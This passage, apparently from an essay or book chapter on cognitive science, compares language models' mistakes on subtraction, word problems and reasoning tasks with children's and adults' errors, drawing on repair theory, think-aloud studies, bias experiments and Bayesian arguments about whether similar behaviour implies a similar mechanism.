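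Diagnosing a pupil in this way is a different skill from doing the arithmetic. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 documented misconceptions into programs like BUGGY's and used them to test nine language models. The models solved 66% of the problems correctly. After seeing one of a pupil's mistakes, they correctly predicted that pupil's answer to a differently worded problem only 40% of the time. Describing the misconception in words did not solve this problem. Three of the larger models averaged 47.5% with a description and 49.3% with an example.

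### Why these bugs and not others

A catalogue of bugs describes what pupils do without explaining why. Someone with enough freedom to edit a correct procedure could make it produce almost any set of wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn therefore proposed repair theory, which is meant to generate the bugs pupils have and none of the absurd ones they never show.

The theory starts from a set of rules for correct subtraction and removes one, to represent something the pupil has forgotten or never learnt. Suppose the missing rule is the one that tells her to borrow when the top digit is too small. On 62 − 38, she applies the ordinary rule for a column and tries to take 8 from 2. She knows that she can't, so she reaches an impasse. A computer program would stop at this point, but a pupil usually improvises. Brown and VanLehn call the improvisation a repair, and the same impasse allows several:

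- She skips the column and leaves a blank.
- She gives up on the problem.
- She swaps the two digits, which gives 6 and the answer 36.
- She falls back on counting, reasons that taking eight things from two leaves nothing, and writes 0.

Each repair produces a bug that researchers have observed. The theory also includes critics, checks that reject a repair if the result looks wrong, for example because it leaves a gap in the middle of the answer. The critic that checks for gaps blocks an absurd bug, but it also blocks the first repair in the list, which some pupils do use. Brown and VanLehn accepted this mismatch because a theory could fit anything if its critics were applied only when convenient.

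Their caution limited how much the theory could explain. It generated only 22 of the 89 subtraction bugs in their collection. Adding conditions chosen to fit the data raised the number to 43, but they left those conditions out of the theory because they had no principle to justify them.

Repair theory also predicts that a pupil's errors can change between tests. If she doesn't remember her repair, she may choose a different one when she reaches the same impasse a few days later, so she might consistently answer 36 on the first test and 30 on the second. Brown and VanLehn had thought of bugs as stable, as they are in computer programs, and reacted to the first signs of switching with "shock and disbelief". They also predicted that a pupil would pause when she first reached an impasse, since inventing a repair should take longer than following a rule. In 1980 the evidence for switching was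 mostly anecdotal, and they had only just built equipment to look for the pauses.

### What the diagnosis takes for granted

The method often fails even for pupils. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reported that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. The method's success depends on conditions that may not hold for a language model.

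Psychologists can use a pupil's known teaching history to interpret errors. In the lessons before borrowing, taking the smaller digit from the larger gives the right answer in every column, so a pupil could plausibly learn to do that. Repair theory also uses the order of lessons. Because teachers introduce ordinary borrowing first, the theory rules out a pupil forgetting it while remembering how to borrow from a zero. A language model has no such sequence of lessons. Its training text mixes correct solutions with pupils' mistakes and probably includes papers about this bug, and outsiders usually can't inspect that text. A model could therefore write 36 because its training text contains other people's wrong answers.

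Psychologists also rely on people sharing a cognitive architecture. The repairs are ordinary human ways of getting unstuck, and Ericsson and Simon's conditions are based on a small working memory. Psychologists don't have to establish either point again for each new pupil. A language model can look back at every digit it has written, so if it fails to reduce the next column after borrowing, forgetting is a less natural explanation than it would be for a child working in her head.

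Predicting answers to new problems is the method that carries over best to language models. A researcher can give a model thousands of subtractions and see whether the Smaller-From-Larger error predicts every digit. If it does, she can reasonably say that the model's answers follow that rule, though she won't know how the network produces them. But current models rarely make this mistake on their own, so most of the evidence comes from models that researchers have told to make it.

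In *Too Smart for Its Own Good*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils in conversations with real teachers, including a third-grader with the Smaller-From-Larger error. They selected conversations in which the pupil had departed from its assigned profile. In the subtraction task, about two thirds of these departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had. They then reran moments when one model, GPT-5.3-chat, had shown too much competence. It did so again in 62% of reruns when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 90% when its instructions included the earlier conversation. These figures don't measure how often the model fails overall, because Xu and colleagues chose moments where it had already failed. But the difference between them shows that a diagnosis based on isolated questions may not predict what a model will do in a lesson, which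 is a serious problem if the diagnosis is supposed to identify a stable procedure.

Psychologists can also check a diagnosis against solving times and interviews. It is an open question whether a model's output offers anything comparable to a solving time. Models are easy to interview, but their answers are hard to interpret. If a user asks a model why it wrote 36, its answer may reflect what explanations of such mistakes usually look like. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of how people explain their own behavior, and there is separate evidence that models' written reasons sometimes leave out what determined their answers.

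A trace seems more promising because the model writes it before the answer, much as a person thinks aloud during a task. However, it is closer to written working than to a running commentary, because writing out steps can greatly improve a model's score, while thinking aloud barely affects how well people do. Unlike the way pupils' remarks are collected, training also favours traces that lead to the right answer, as it did for R1-Zero.

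Ericsson and Simon's argument about subgoals is also weaker here. They trusted specific, relevant details because it was hard to imagine what else could produce them, but a network that has learnt from a vast number of worked solutions could produce them too.

### Model traces beside human think-aloud records

Researchers have nevertheless begun to compare the two kinds of record directly. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. At each step, GPT-4.1 had to generate the next remark in the role of a novice. In one condition it received only the student's previous remark, and in the other it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

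To measure how close the model came, the researchers used a small network that turns each remark into a list of numbers, or vector, so that remarks with similar meanings point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the measure is

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The average similarity between the model's remark and the student's was 0.16 with little context and 0.19 with more. These values are low but hard to interpret without knowing how similar two students' remarks would be at the same step.

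The coherence result is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. The model's remarks were closer to what came just before than the students' own next remarks were, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began reconstructing the whole problem and continued through a multi-step solution.

The model overestimated the students' chances of getting the next step right. Its average estimate was 69% with little context and 83% with more, but the students were right only about 36% of the time. A smaller open model showed the same tendencies. The researchers suggest that models learn mostly from polished expert solutions and lack the memory limits and frustration that break up a novice's speech. However, they deliberately used a minimal prompt, so another prompt might do better. The study tested how well a model imitates a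 novice, not whether its own problem solving resembles a person's.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, come closer to that second question. They listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as checking a step, working backwards from the goal and judging one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 scored each trace for each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The first version, which The Decoder reported on, had 171,485 model traces and only 54 human ones. The current version has 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The fairest comparison uses 30 problems that both people and models solved, with one trace from each of 15 models per problem.

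Every element in the human records also appeared in the models' traces. After adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models. Awareness of the situation and awareness of one's own abilities were more common in people. The recording method may explain part of the difference, since people who think aloud leave well-practised steps unsaid.

People and models differed more clearly when they got the answer wrong. People's average score for logical coherence was 1.81 in correct solutions and 1.02 in incorrect ones, while the models' score fell only from 1.94 to about 1.76. A coherent account is therefore some evidence that a person's thinking went well, but much weaker evidence for a model, perhaps because models have learnt to write coherently whether or not their solution is correct.

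People also devoted more of their talk to monitoring themselves when they went wrong, and some said they were not good at this type of problem. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in self-monitoring between the models' correct and incorrect traces, so R1's similar remark about the robe problem is weak evidence that it was struggling.

These comparisons also depend on which text the researchers use. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted steps into categories that educators use, such as remembering, applying and evaluating. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in reasoning models' traces but 5.4% in the tidier solutions the models presented afterwards. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) contrasts thinking aloud with describing and explaining one's thinking, and a polished solution is a form of explanation.

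Coding the steps is another weakness. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) labels each sentence of models' traces using a scheme based on a theory of human problem solving, but labels designed for people may not identify the same things in a model. Human coders may also disagree about what a model is doing. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners* (2026), annotators labelled the kinds of reasoning in 68 traces from two related models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other. A revised scheme raised the first figure to 0.48 but the second only to 0.19. With agreement this low, an apparent match between a model's strategy and a person's may partly reflect who applied the labels.

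## Word problems: where models make the same errors as children

Researchers can avoid labelling steps by scoring only the final answers and choosing problems that a human-like solver should find harder. Opedal and colleagues took this approach in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, which is still the clearest test of whether models and children struggle with the same word problems. The models in the study are now far behind the best ones, but they made many mistakes, which the method requires.

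### Three steps and three biases

Opedal and colleagues divide solving a word problem into three steps. In text comprehension, a child reads the problem and forms a mental model of who has what and how the amounts relate. In solution planning, she turns that mental model into arithmetic, such as 5 − 3. In solution execution, she does the arithmetic. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since a child who uses direct translation goes straight from the words to the arithmetic. For each step, they chose one feature that, according to earlier research, makes problems harder for children.

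For text comprehension, the feature is the wording of the comparison. The wording is consistent in "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" and inconsistent in "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob", where the keyword "more" is misleading. There is strong evidence that people have a consistency bias, meaning that they tend to do better on the consistent wording. Kónya and Vértessy (2026), in *Factors affecting the difficulty of comparison-type word problems in primary mathematics*, confirmed this bias in a survey of 651 Hungarian pupils aged 9 to 11. Earlier studies that they review found that inconsistent wording also slows people down.

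However, the two sentences differ in more than the keyword. The consistent one compares Bob with Alice, whose number of apples is given, while the inconsistent one compares Alice with Bob, whose number is unknown. Kónya and Vértessy treat the role of the unknown, meaning which quantity in the comparison the pupil has to find, as a separate source of difficulty. Pupils in their survey did worst when the unknown was the reference point. A child or model that answers 8 may therefore have trouble with the direction of the comparison and not only with the word "more".

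For solution planning, the feature is the type of situation. In a transfer problem, something changes hands. For example, Alice has 5 apples and gives 3 to Bob, so how many does she have now? The arithmetic is 5 − 3, as in the comparison problem, but young children find the transfer problem easier. They can act it out by counting out five apples, taking three away and counting the rest. In a comparison problem there is nothing to take away, so they have to match one person's apples against the other's, which seems to be a more sophisticated strategy. Opedal and colleagues call this difference "transfer versus comparison bias".

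The feature for solution execution is whether the arithmetic needs a carry or a borrow. Needing one makes the problem harder, which is called the carry effect. Psychologists attribute this effect partly to working memory, because the child has to remember the carried digit while working on the next column.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

Opedal and colleagues wrote a program to generate new problems that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The program chose a structure, such as a starting amount followed by a purchase and a comparison, filled in names, objects and numbers, and used templates to turn the result into sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then corrected mistakes such as "watchs". This model sometimes rewrote an inconsistent sentence as a consistent one with the same meaning, which Opedal and colleagues took as an early hint of the bias. They filtered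 out those cases, checked 100 examples for each test by hand, and found no errors.

The problems come in pairs. In one problem from the consistency test, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18 more, and Natalie has 16 fewer desks than Avery. In its partner, the last statement would instead be that Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie. Natalie has 17 desks in both. The transfer and comparison problems in a pair also share their numbers and names, and take one to five calculations to solve.

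The two problems in the carry test must use different numbers but have the same answer. A suitable pair would be 465 − 132 and 512 − 179, which both equal 333, but only the second requires borrowing. All the numbers have three digits because children may remember the answers to smaller problems.

Each test has 500 pairs. The effect of a feature is the average difference in correctness within a pair:

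effect = E[Y(x) − Y(x′) | Z]

Here Y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, x is the version that children find easier, x′ is the version they find harder, and Z is the set of problems that the program generates for that test. The estimate from 500 pairs is

estimated effect = (1/500) × Σ [Yᵢ(x) − Yᵢ(x′)]

A pair adds nothing to the sum if the model gets both versions right or both wrong. It adds 1 if the model solves only the easier version and −1 if it solves only the harder one. A positive effect therefore means the model does worse on the versions that children find harder.

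Less careful comparisons can mislead. A 2025 paper called GSM-Symbolic altered school word problems and treated the fall in models' scores as a sign that they match patterns instead of reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined this result using a measure of how large the numbers in a problem are:

γ = Σ log(n)

γ is the sum of the logarithms of all the whole numbers that a problem gives in digits. In base 10, a problem containing 5 and 3 has a γ of about 1.2, and one containing 500 and 300 has a γ of about 5.2. Larger numbers are probably rarer in the training text, so models are more likely to miscalculate with them. A fall in scores may therefore reflect difficulty with arithmetic rather than reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 re-run with GPT-4o and two Claude models, also found that some of the supposedly irrelevant details in the altered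 problems could reasonably have affected the answer. Without those problems, the drop in scores was far smaller. Opedal and colleagues' consistency test avoids both complications because the two versions of a problem contain the same numbers and facts.

### What the models got wrong

Opedal and colleagues tested LLaMA2 (Meta), Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI), and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI). Some were base models, which have only learnt to predict text, and others, with "Chat" or "Instruct" in their names, had further training in following instructions. The researchers prompted the models either to answer straight away or to think step by step first, which gave 23 combinations of model and prompt.

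Consistency bias was significant in 20 of the 23. When LLaMA2 13B Chat wrote out its steps, it solved 335 of the 500 consistent problems (67.0%) and 143 of the 500 inconsistent ones (28.6%), so in at least 192 pairs it solved only the consistent version. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the study, solved 90.4% of the consistent problems and 72.4% of the inconsistent ones, so the inconsistent wording nearly tripled its errors.

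The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. In each pair of figures, the first is for the version that children find easier.

| Model and prompt | Consistent / inconsistent | Transfer / comparison | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B, answer only | 9.6 / 4.8 | 21.8 / 13.0 | 64.8 / 60.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B, written steps | 16.4 / 6.0 | 18.8 / 13.6 | 33.2 / 38.8 |
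| LLaMA2 13B Chat, answer only | 16.4 / 11.8 | 25.4 / 18.2 | 65.6 / 59.6 |
| LLaMA2 13B Chat, written steps | 67.0 / 28.6 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, answer only | 23.4 / 21.8 | 42.6 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 96.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, written steps | 85.4 / 71.6 | 98.2 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 94.6 |

Most models also did better on transfer problems than on comparison problems. The clearest exception was the base version of Mistral 7B with written steps, which solved 49.8% of the transfers and 58.8% of the comparisons. With written steps, the gap between transfers and comparisons widened with problem length in the instruction-tuned models but narrowed in the base models. Nobody seems to have measured how problem length affects this gap in children, so we can't tell which kind of model is more like them.

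Writing out steps raised accuracy on the first two tests for most models but usually enlarged the bias too. Low accuracy without steps explains only part of the increase. A model that solves only 16% of the easier problems cannot show a gap of more than 16 points, but LLaMA2 13B Chat's bias also grew when measured by odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Without steps, its odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high on consistent wording as on inconsistent wording, and with steps they were about 5 times as high. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap instead fell from 9.4 points to 1.4 when it wrote out its steps.

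Later evidence also suggests that written steps do not always strengthen a bias. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested models on comparisons in contexts that either agreed with their prior knowledge or reversed it. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and comparison type, accuracy was higher when the context agreed with that knowledge. More step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the reversed problems in 98 of the 110. A longer trace may let a model override its first tendency, whereas LLaMA2's short traces may mostly have stated that tendency.

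Opedal and colleagues tested no children themselves, but compared the direction of each effect with published findings. They could obtain the original problems from only one earlier study, which tested undergraduates on eight pairs of problems. On those pairs, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct with written steps solved all the consistent problems and 62.5% of the inconsistent ones. This drop was about as large as the weaker students' drop, but it wasn't statistically significant with so few problems.

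The measure is also coarser than Brown and Burton's diagnosis of subtraction bugs, which predicts the digits a pupil will write. Opedal and colleagues' formula counts all wrong answers equally, so a model that answers 8 to the question about Bob's apples scores the same as one that answers 11, though only 8 is the mistake children are known for. The results show that many models and children have difficulty with the same wording, but not that they make the same mistake.

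### The missing carry effect

Only one of the 23 carry effects was significant after Opedal and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, and it was the opposite of the effect seen in children. LLaMA2 7B with written steps solved 38.8% of problems with a carry and 33.2% of those without. Its accuracy had roughly halved when it was asked for steps, so this result may have little to do with carrying.

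The smaller LLaMA2 models leave some room for doubt. When they answered directly, all four versions with 7 or 13 billion parameters did worse on problems with a carry, by about 5 to 7 points. Each gap would be statistically significant at the usual threshold if it were the only test. But the four gaps aren't independent evidence, because they come from closely related models working on the same problems. When the models wrote out their steps, the gaps disappeared or reversed.

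The better models are more informative. Mixtral 8x7B, answering directly, solved 95.4% of the problems without a carry and 93.6% of those with one. Given the sample size, that difference is compatible with anything from no effect to a gap of about 4 points. Telling the open models to think "as a grade-school child would" didn't produce a clear carry effect either, though it left the other two biases in place and sometimes strengthened them.

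Opedal and colleagues suggest that carrying may not burden a model the way it burdens a child, since a model doesn't have the same kind of working memory. But their test measures only accuracy, and a carry could make a model do more work, such as writing a longer trace, without causing more mistakes.

### Training text or a similar procedure

Opedal and colleagues consider two explanations for the biases they found. Models may have learnt a procedure like the one people use, including the error-prone step of turning an inconsistent sentence around. The bias may instead come from the training text. People who find inconsistent wording awkward will tend to avoid it, and models may handle wording badly if it is rare in that text.

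The researchers prefer to attribute the models' consistency bias to the training text, partly because adults also show this bias and presumably wrote most of that text. In the data they used as a stand-in for it, consistent wording outnumbered inconsistent wording by five to one. But this ratio comes from only 18 cases, 15 consistent and 3 inconsistent, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from below 2 to 1 to above 20 to 1.

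The missing carry effect fits this explanation fairly well. Writers have no obvious reason to avoid numbers that need a carry. If digits were random, about two thirds of additions of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit answer would involve at least one carry, so problems with carries need not be rarer in the training text. Transfer versus comparison bias fits less well, because Opedal and colleagues knew of no evidence that adults have it.

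*Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) provides some independent support for the importance of familiar wording. It found that models misapply familiar strategies to problems that are easy to understand but use unfamiliar sentence structures. We would expect this if models struggle with "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob" because that wording is rare. But the models could still be using a human-like procedure, since people can also learn a poor procedure from seeing mostly consistent problems.

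Opedal and colleagues suggest looking at biases that children have and adults do not, to separate the explanations. Text written mostly by adults should contain little trace of such a bias, so imitation would be a harder explanation to defend if a model showed it. But, as with the subtraction bugs, the training text probably includes descriptions of children's mistakes.

The consistency result may even count against a human-like process in one respect. A change of wording shouldn't much affect a solver who pictures Alice's and Bob's apples, as long as the new sentence isn't much harder to understand. Opedal and colleagues mention this as a possible argument that language models do not build mental models, but they make no claim either way.

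### Solving problems without making sense of them

In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Anselm Strohmaier and four other mathematics educators argue that models translate a problem directly into a solution without considering the situation it describes. They reviewed 213 studies of how models solve word problems. The problem set GSM8K appeared in 146 of these, and most of the popular sets consist of what they call standard problems, which can be solved by applying the obvious operations to the given numbers. Some older sets were so predictable that earlier AI programs answered 60% to 80% of the problems correctly even after researchers had deleted the question.

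Other problems require some thought about the real world. Steve buys 4 planks, each 2.5 metres long. How many 1-metre planks can he saw from them? The answer is 8, because each plank yields only two, but multiplying 4 by 2.5 gives 10. A more extreme example is the old question "A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. How old is the captain?" In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders combined the numbers, for example by adding them to get 36. They may have known this was absurd but still believed that a school problem must have a numerical answer.

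Strohmaier and colleagues gave 287 problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and coded all 7,175 answers by hand. On the 213 standard problems, accuracy ranged from 86% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 100% for the reasoning model o3. On 39 classic problems that teachers and psychologists have used to test sense-making, the share of acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% for GPT-5. When a problem had no sensible solution, o3 calculated an answer as if nothing were wrong 29% of the time. The models mostly refused to answer when the question was obviously unrelated to the numbers, as in the captain problem, but often missed subtler flaws. Ma, Dai and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, likewise found that models often treat unreasonable problems as well posed, or else correct themselves repeatedly and at length.

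The models' errors here do resemble children's. Strohmaier and colleagues also argue that language models never build a model of the situation, because they produce text token by token according to learnt probabilities. But producing text this way leaves open what the network computes to choose each token, so the conclusion doesn't follow. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 both write token by token, yet GPT-5 did much better on the classic problems.

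Expectations about the task may explain some of the errors. Before each problem, the models were told only that they were solving a mathematical word problem, and a pupil who hears that from a teacher also expects to calculate something. Strohmaier and colleagues think that training or prompting models to consider the real situation would probably improve their answers. If so, some of the failures reflect how a model interprets the task and are weaker evidence of what it can represent.

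### When models stop making mistakes

No published study seems to have repeated all three of Opedal and colleagues' tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Simply repeating them might not reveal much. If a model solves every problem, as o3 did with the standard ones, every pair contributes 0 and the estimated effect is 0, whether the model has no bias or has one that it always corrects.

Larger samples are of limited help when a model rarely makes errors. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of consistent problems and 0.2% of inconsistent ones. The inconsistent wording doubles its error rate, but 500 pairs would contain one or two errors in total. A researcher would need about 24,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

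High accuracy may also depend on familiarity with the test. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests of cognitive bias, and suggests that the models may recognise the problems from their training text. Using new names and numbers partly guards against this, but models can still learn the general form of a problem about who has more apples.

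Some researchers have therefore made the wording less familiar. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, gave models 500 pairs of problems about family relationships. One version used ordinary words for the relationships, and the other used invented words with explicit definitions. The logical structure was the same, but Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, was 35.6 percentage points more accurate with ordinary words, and the larger Qwen3.8-Max was 5.4 points more accurate. Changes to the prompt and the amount of reasoning allowed could substantially reduce the gap. *Semantic Deception* (2025) found that misleading associations could disrupt even simple addition. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did worse than the non-reasoning V3.

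These studies show that wording still affects some recent models. They don't show that the models have children's biases, because neither experiment tests a difficulty that psychologists have established in children. Pashby's gap could also arise because a solver has to keep looking up the definitions of unfamiliar words, which would probably slow people down too.

Asking a strong model to act like a child does not reliably bring back the errors. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models played Norwegian pupils of 10 or 11 taking a reading test. The most capable models scored close to 98%, and their score distribution was further from the real pupils' than that of a simulator that was more or less guessing. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.518 for the guesser and 0.006 for a separate group of real pupils.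 *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models tend to agree with one another, but not with students, about which questions are hard.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had open models simulate whole classes of pupils taking American mathematics tests, and used the simulated answers to estimate how hard each question was. Gemma predicted the real difficulty better than Llama and Qwen, although it is worse at mathematics. A test designer might reasonably choose Gemma for this reason, but the result is harder for a cognitive scientist to interpret, because a weak model may fail the questions that children fail just because long or complicated questions are difficult for both.

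Researchers can also train a model to make the mistakes. Ross and Andreas did this after finding that existing models were much worse at simulating pupils' errors than at solving problems correctly. They trained a second model to infer the misconception from a pupil's work. A model trained to simulate pupils might answer 8 to the question about Bob's apples whenever its assigned misconception leads to that answer, but the mistake would be weak evidence about how models naturally solve word problems, because the researchers had trained the model to make it.

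## Why the same errors can have different causes

Premise 4 is that the mechanism behind an error in people is also the best explanation for the same error in a model. This premise is hard to assess when a model answers 8 to the question about Bob's apples without having been trained to make that mistake.

### From mechanism to behaviour and back

If a model solves problems by the same mechanism as people, its behaviour should match theirs, but matching behaviour does not prove that the mechanism is the same. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this mistaken inference in much of the research that compares neural networks with the brain. Researchers observe that a network's outputs or internal activity correlate with human data and conclude that the network does what people do. This error is called affirming the consequent,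 and another example is concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so you can't learn how the gears in the first work by taking the second apart.

If a shared mechanism leads to matching behaviour, then behaviour that fails to match is evidence against a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin observe that researchers rarely draw this conclusion. For example, an image classifier may label a photo of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers usually respond by adjusting the network or its training, and still treat its successes as evidence that it resembles human vision. The missing carry effect in Opedal and colleagues' tests is a similar mismatch, and it should count against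 the idea that those models add as children do, unless accuracy was the wrong measure for detecting the effect.

A strict ban on affirming the consequent would rule out most of science, because scientists, like a doctor who infers measles from a rash, often reason from effect to cause. Guest and Martin say they don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. The doctor's inference is reasonable if few other illnesses produce that rash. Similarly, it is reasonable to infer from a model's errors that it solves problems as people do if few other processes would produce the same errors.

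### How much a match is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a model has a human-like mechanism and a 0.8 probability that it imitates human text in some other way. She then finds a human-like pattern of errors. A human-like mechanism would produce this pattern with probability 0.9, and imitation would produce it with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, her new probability for the human-like mechanism is

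(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.22

If imitation would produce the pattern with a probability of only 0.1, the result is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The model matches people equally well in both cases, but her belief barely changes in the first because the rival explanation also predicted the pattern. If the pattern had not appeared in that case, her probability for the human-like mechanism would have dropped to 0.11, so the test could lower her belief in that mechanism more than it could raise it.

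Collecting more matches adds only limited evidence. Ten independent patterns, each with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, would raise a probability of 0.2 to about 0.45. But the patterns are unlikely to be independent, because a model that imitates human writing well will tend to reproduce many human patterns at once. Flexible models are another difficulty. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who wrote in 1988 that one network could simulate results implying mutually exclusive psychological processes. If a network can fit the data whichever process people use, we can't infer the process from a good fit.

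Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but researchers can at least ask what each rival explanation predicts. For language models, the main rivals are these:

- The training text contains people's errors, and the model reproduces them.
- The model favours answers that are common in text, and people's wrong answers are often common ones.
- The problems are hard for any solver, human or not.
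- Researchers trained the model on people's responses.

### Errors and common answers in the training text

A colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When was the cave half full? The answer is day 59, but many people say 30. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 problems with this sort of trap to people and to ten OpenAI models. The smallest models mostly gave answers that made little sense. Larger ones fell into the trap, and then the error almost disappeared:

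| Solver | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

Psychologists usually attribute a tempting wrong answer to fast, intuitive thinking that the person doesn't stop to check. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that a model answering without written steps cannot deliberate, so its error must come from something like intuition. They add that AI typically works in fundamentally different ways from people, even when the outputs are similar.

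Copying could also explain the errors. The researchers wrote new versions of the problems so that the models could not repeat a memorised answer, but the general types are famous, and writing about them often mentions the tempting answer. The 80% figure fits this explanation fairly well. If 55% of people answer 30 days, a model that always gives the most common human answer will make that error every time, which is more often than people do.

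Some correct answers were no more human-like than the errors. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models each solved 15% of the problems. Nearly all the problems they solved were of a type where the answer is the number that appears most often in the question. They tended to repeat the most frequent number on other problems too.

Written steps explain only part of the later improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, the tempting answer fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only to 28% because the model made other mistakes. Its successor, ChatGPT-4, still solved 88% of the problems when told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. The 2026 study of language models and dice found that the latest commercial models no longer make such errors on the classic tests. Whether a psychologist found a strong human bias or none would therefore have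 depended on which model they tested, GPT-3-davinci-003 or ChatGPT-4.

A model can also give a wrong answer because that answer is common, even if nobody made that particular mistake in the training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding rule was the same. GPT-4's greater trouble counting to 29 than to 30 has a similar explanation. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 did much better on such tasks but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text.

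People also tend to see what they expect, for example when they miss a misprint. People and models could therefore make the same errors on problems where the expected answer is wrong because both are sensitive to what is likely, even if the steps that follow are not similar.

### When beliefs interfere with logic

Most people notice that the conclusion of this argument doesn't follow: "All students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors." When "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", many people accept the argument, although it has the same invalid form. Psychologists call this a content effect, because what the problem is about affects reasoning that should depend only on its logical form.

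*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and five language models answered the same newly written problems. The models were Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of its PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. Problems that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models, even after the researchers accounted for believability.

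The models' results were less like people's on the Wason selection task, a card puzzle. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The right choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. They do better with realistic rules, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Realistic rules also helped the models, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. However, the large models generally did better than people, and their mistakes followed a different pattern.

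One explanation for the shared errors is that people and models both mix what they know with the logic of the problem. Another is that "some students write essays" is a more likely sentence than "some students are professors", so a model favours it regardless of the premises. At a coarse level these explanations are nearly the same, and a psychologist could reasonably say that familiarity sways people too. The syllogism results are decent evidence for a similarity at that level, but little evidence that models and people go through the same steps, and the different mistakes on the card puzzle count against it.

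Results like these can also help test theories about people. Some theories explain content effects with a special mechanism for a particular setting. If a language model does better on realistic rules even though nobody built such a mechanism into it, the effect alone doesn't show that people need one.

Content effects have lasted longer than the errors about bats. In the 2026 experiments with reversed facts and invented words, models still did better when the content was familiar, though more reasoning often improved their answers to the unfamiliar versions.

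### Problems that are hard for any solver

Some error patterns appear in almost anything that makes mistakes. In a digit-span test, a person repeats a list of digits from memory. A solver that gets each digit right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will repeat a list of three correctly 86% of the time and a list of nine only 63% of the time. If a model also does worse on longer lists, that is therefore very weak evidence that it has a human-like memory.

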